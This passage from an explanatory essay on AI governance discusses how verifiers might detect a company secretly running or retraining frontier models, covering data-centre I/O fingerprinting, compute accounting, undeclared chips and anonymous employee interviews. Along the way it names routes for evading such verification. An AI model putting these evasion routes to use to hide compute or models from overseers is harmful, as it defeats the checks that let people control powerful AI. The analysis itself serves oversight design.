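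Kimpson's detector looked for training and had learned to accept the running of a model. It would therefore miss an executive who secretly used L8 after it was finished. To catch that, a verifier would need to know which model was running.

One way to check a claim about which model was used is to repeat the computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. A separate, secure group of computers could then run the declared model on the same inputs and check that it produced the same outputs. An answer from L8 would not match. The proposal does not cover how to make sure that the data centre has no secret means of communication.

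Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result. Baker and colleagues think engineers can fix this, for example by calculating with whole numbers. But in 2025 they judged that companies and states could get around hardware-based verification until researchers made substantial progress.

Even perfect compute accounts would miss some dangerous models. Baker and colleagues designed their system to find uses of thousands of chips over several months. Retraining a copy of L7 to obey one person might take far less. The copy could also do a lot of harm while running on few chips, though a plotter who wanted millions of AI workers would need many more. Compute accounting therefore protects better against a secret successor to L7 than against a secretly retrained copy.

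The accounts also cannot cover chips that nobody has declared. Larkspur might rent some through another company or build a data centre abroad. Verifiers could compare its declarations with chip makers' sales and cloud providers' records, and intelligence agencies could look for unexplained buildings and power use. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this kind of monitoring needs no cooperation from the company and exposes few of its technical secrets. The great powers limited battleships between the world wars partly because spies could see them being built. A huge data centre is also hard to hide, although what it is running is easier to conceal.

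### Asking people what is missing

Employees may notice an undeclared model that the hardware checks miss. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees visit a building the verifier controls and check what the company has declared about their work. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so managers could not tell who had reported something. A supervised computer could show each employee only the relevant declarations, without giving the verifier a copy.

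An engineer at Larkspur might notice that the list included L7 but not L8, and she could say so without revealing how L8 worked. A data-centre technician or an accountant might also know about chips the company had left out. The visits need no new technology, so they could begin before the sensors and enclaves are ready.

Baker and colleagues admit that a company could defeat the interviews by telling very few people and choosing loyal ones. A project the size of L8 would normally involve researchers, engineers, data-centre staff and suppliers, but secretly retraining a copy of L7 might involve only two or three people.
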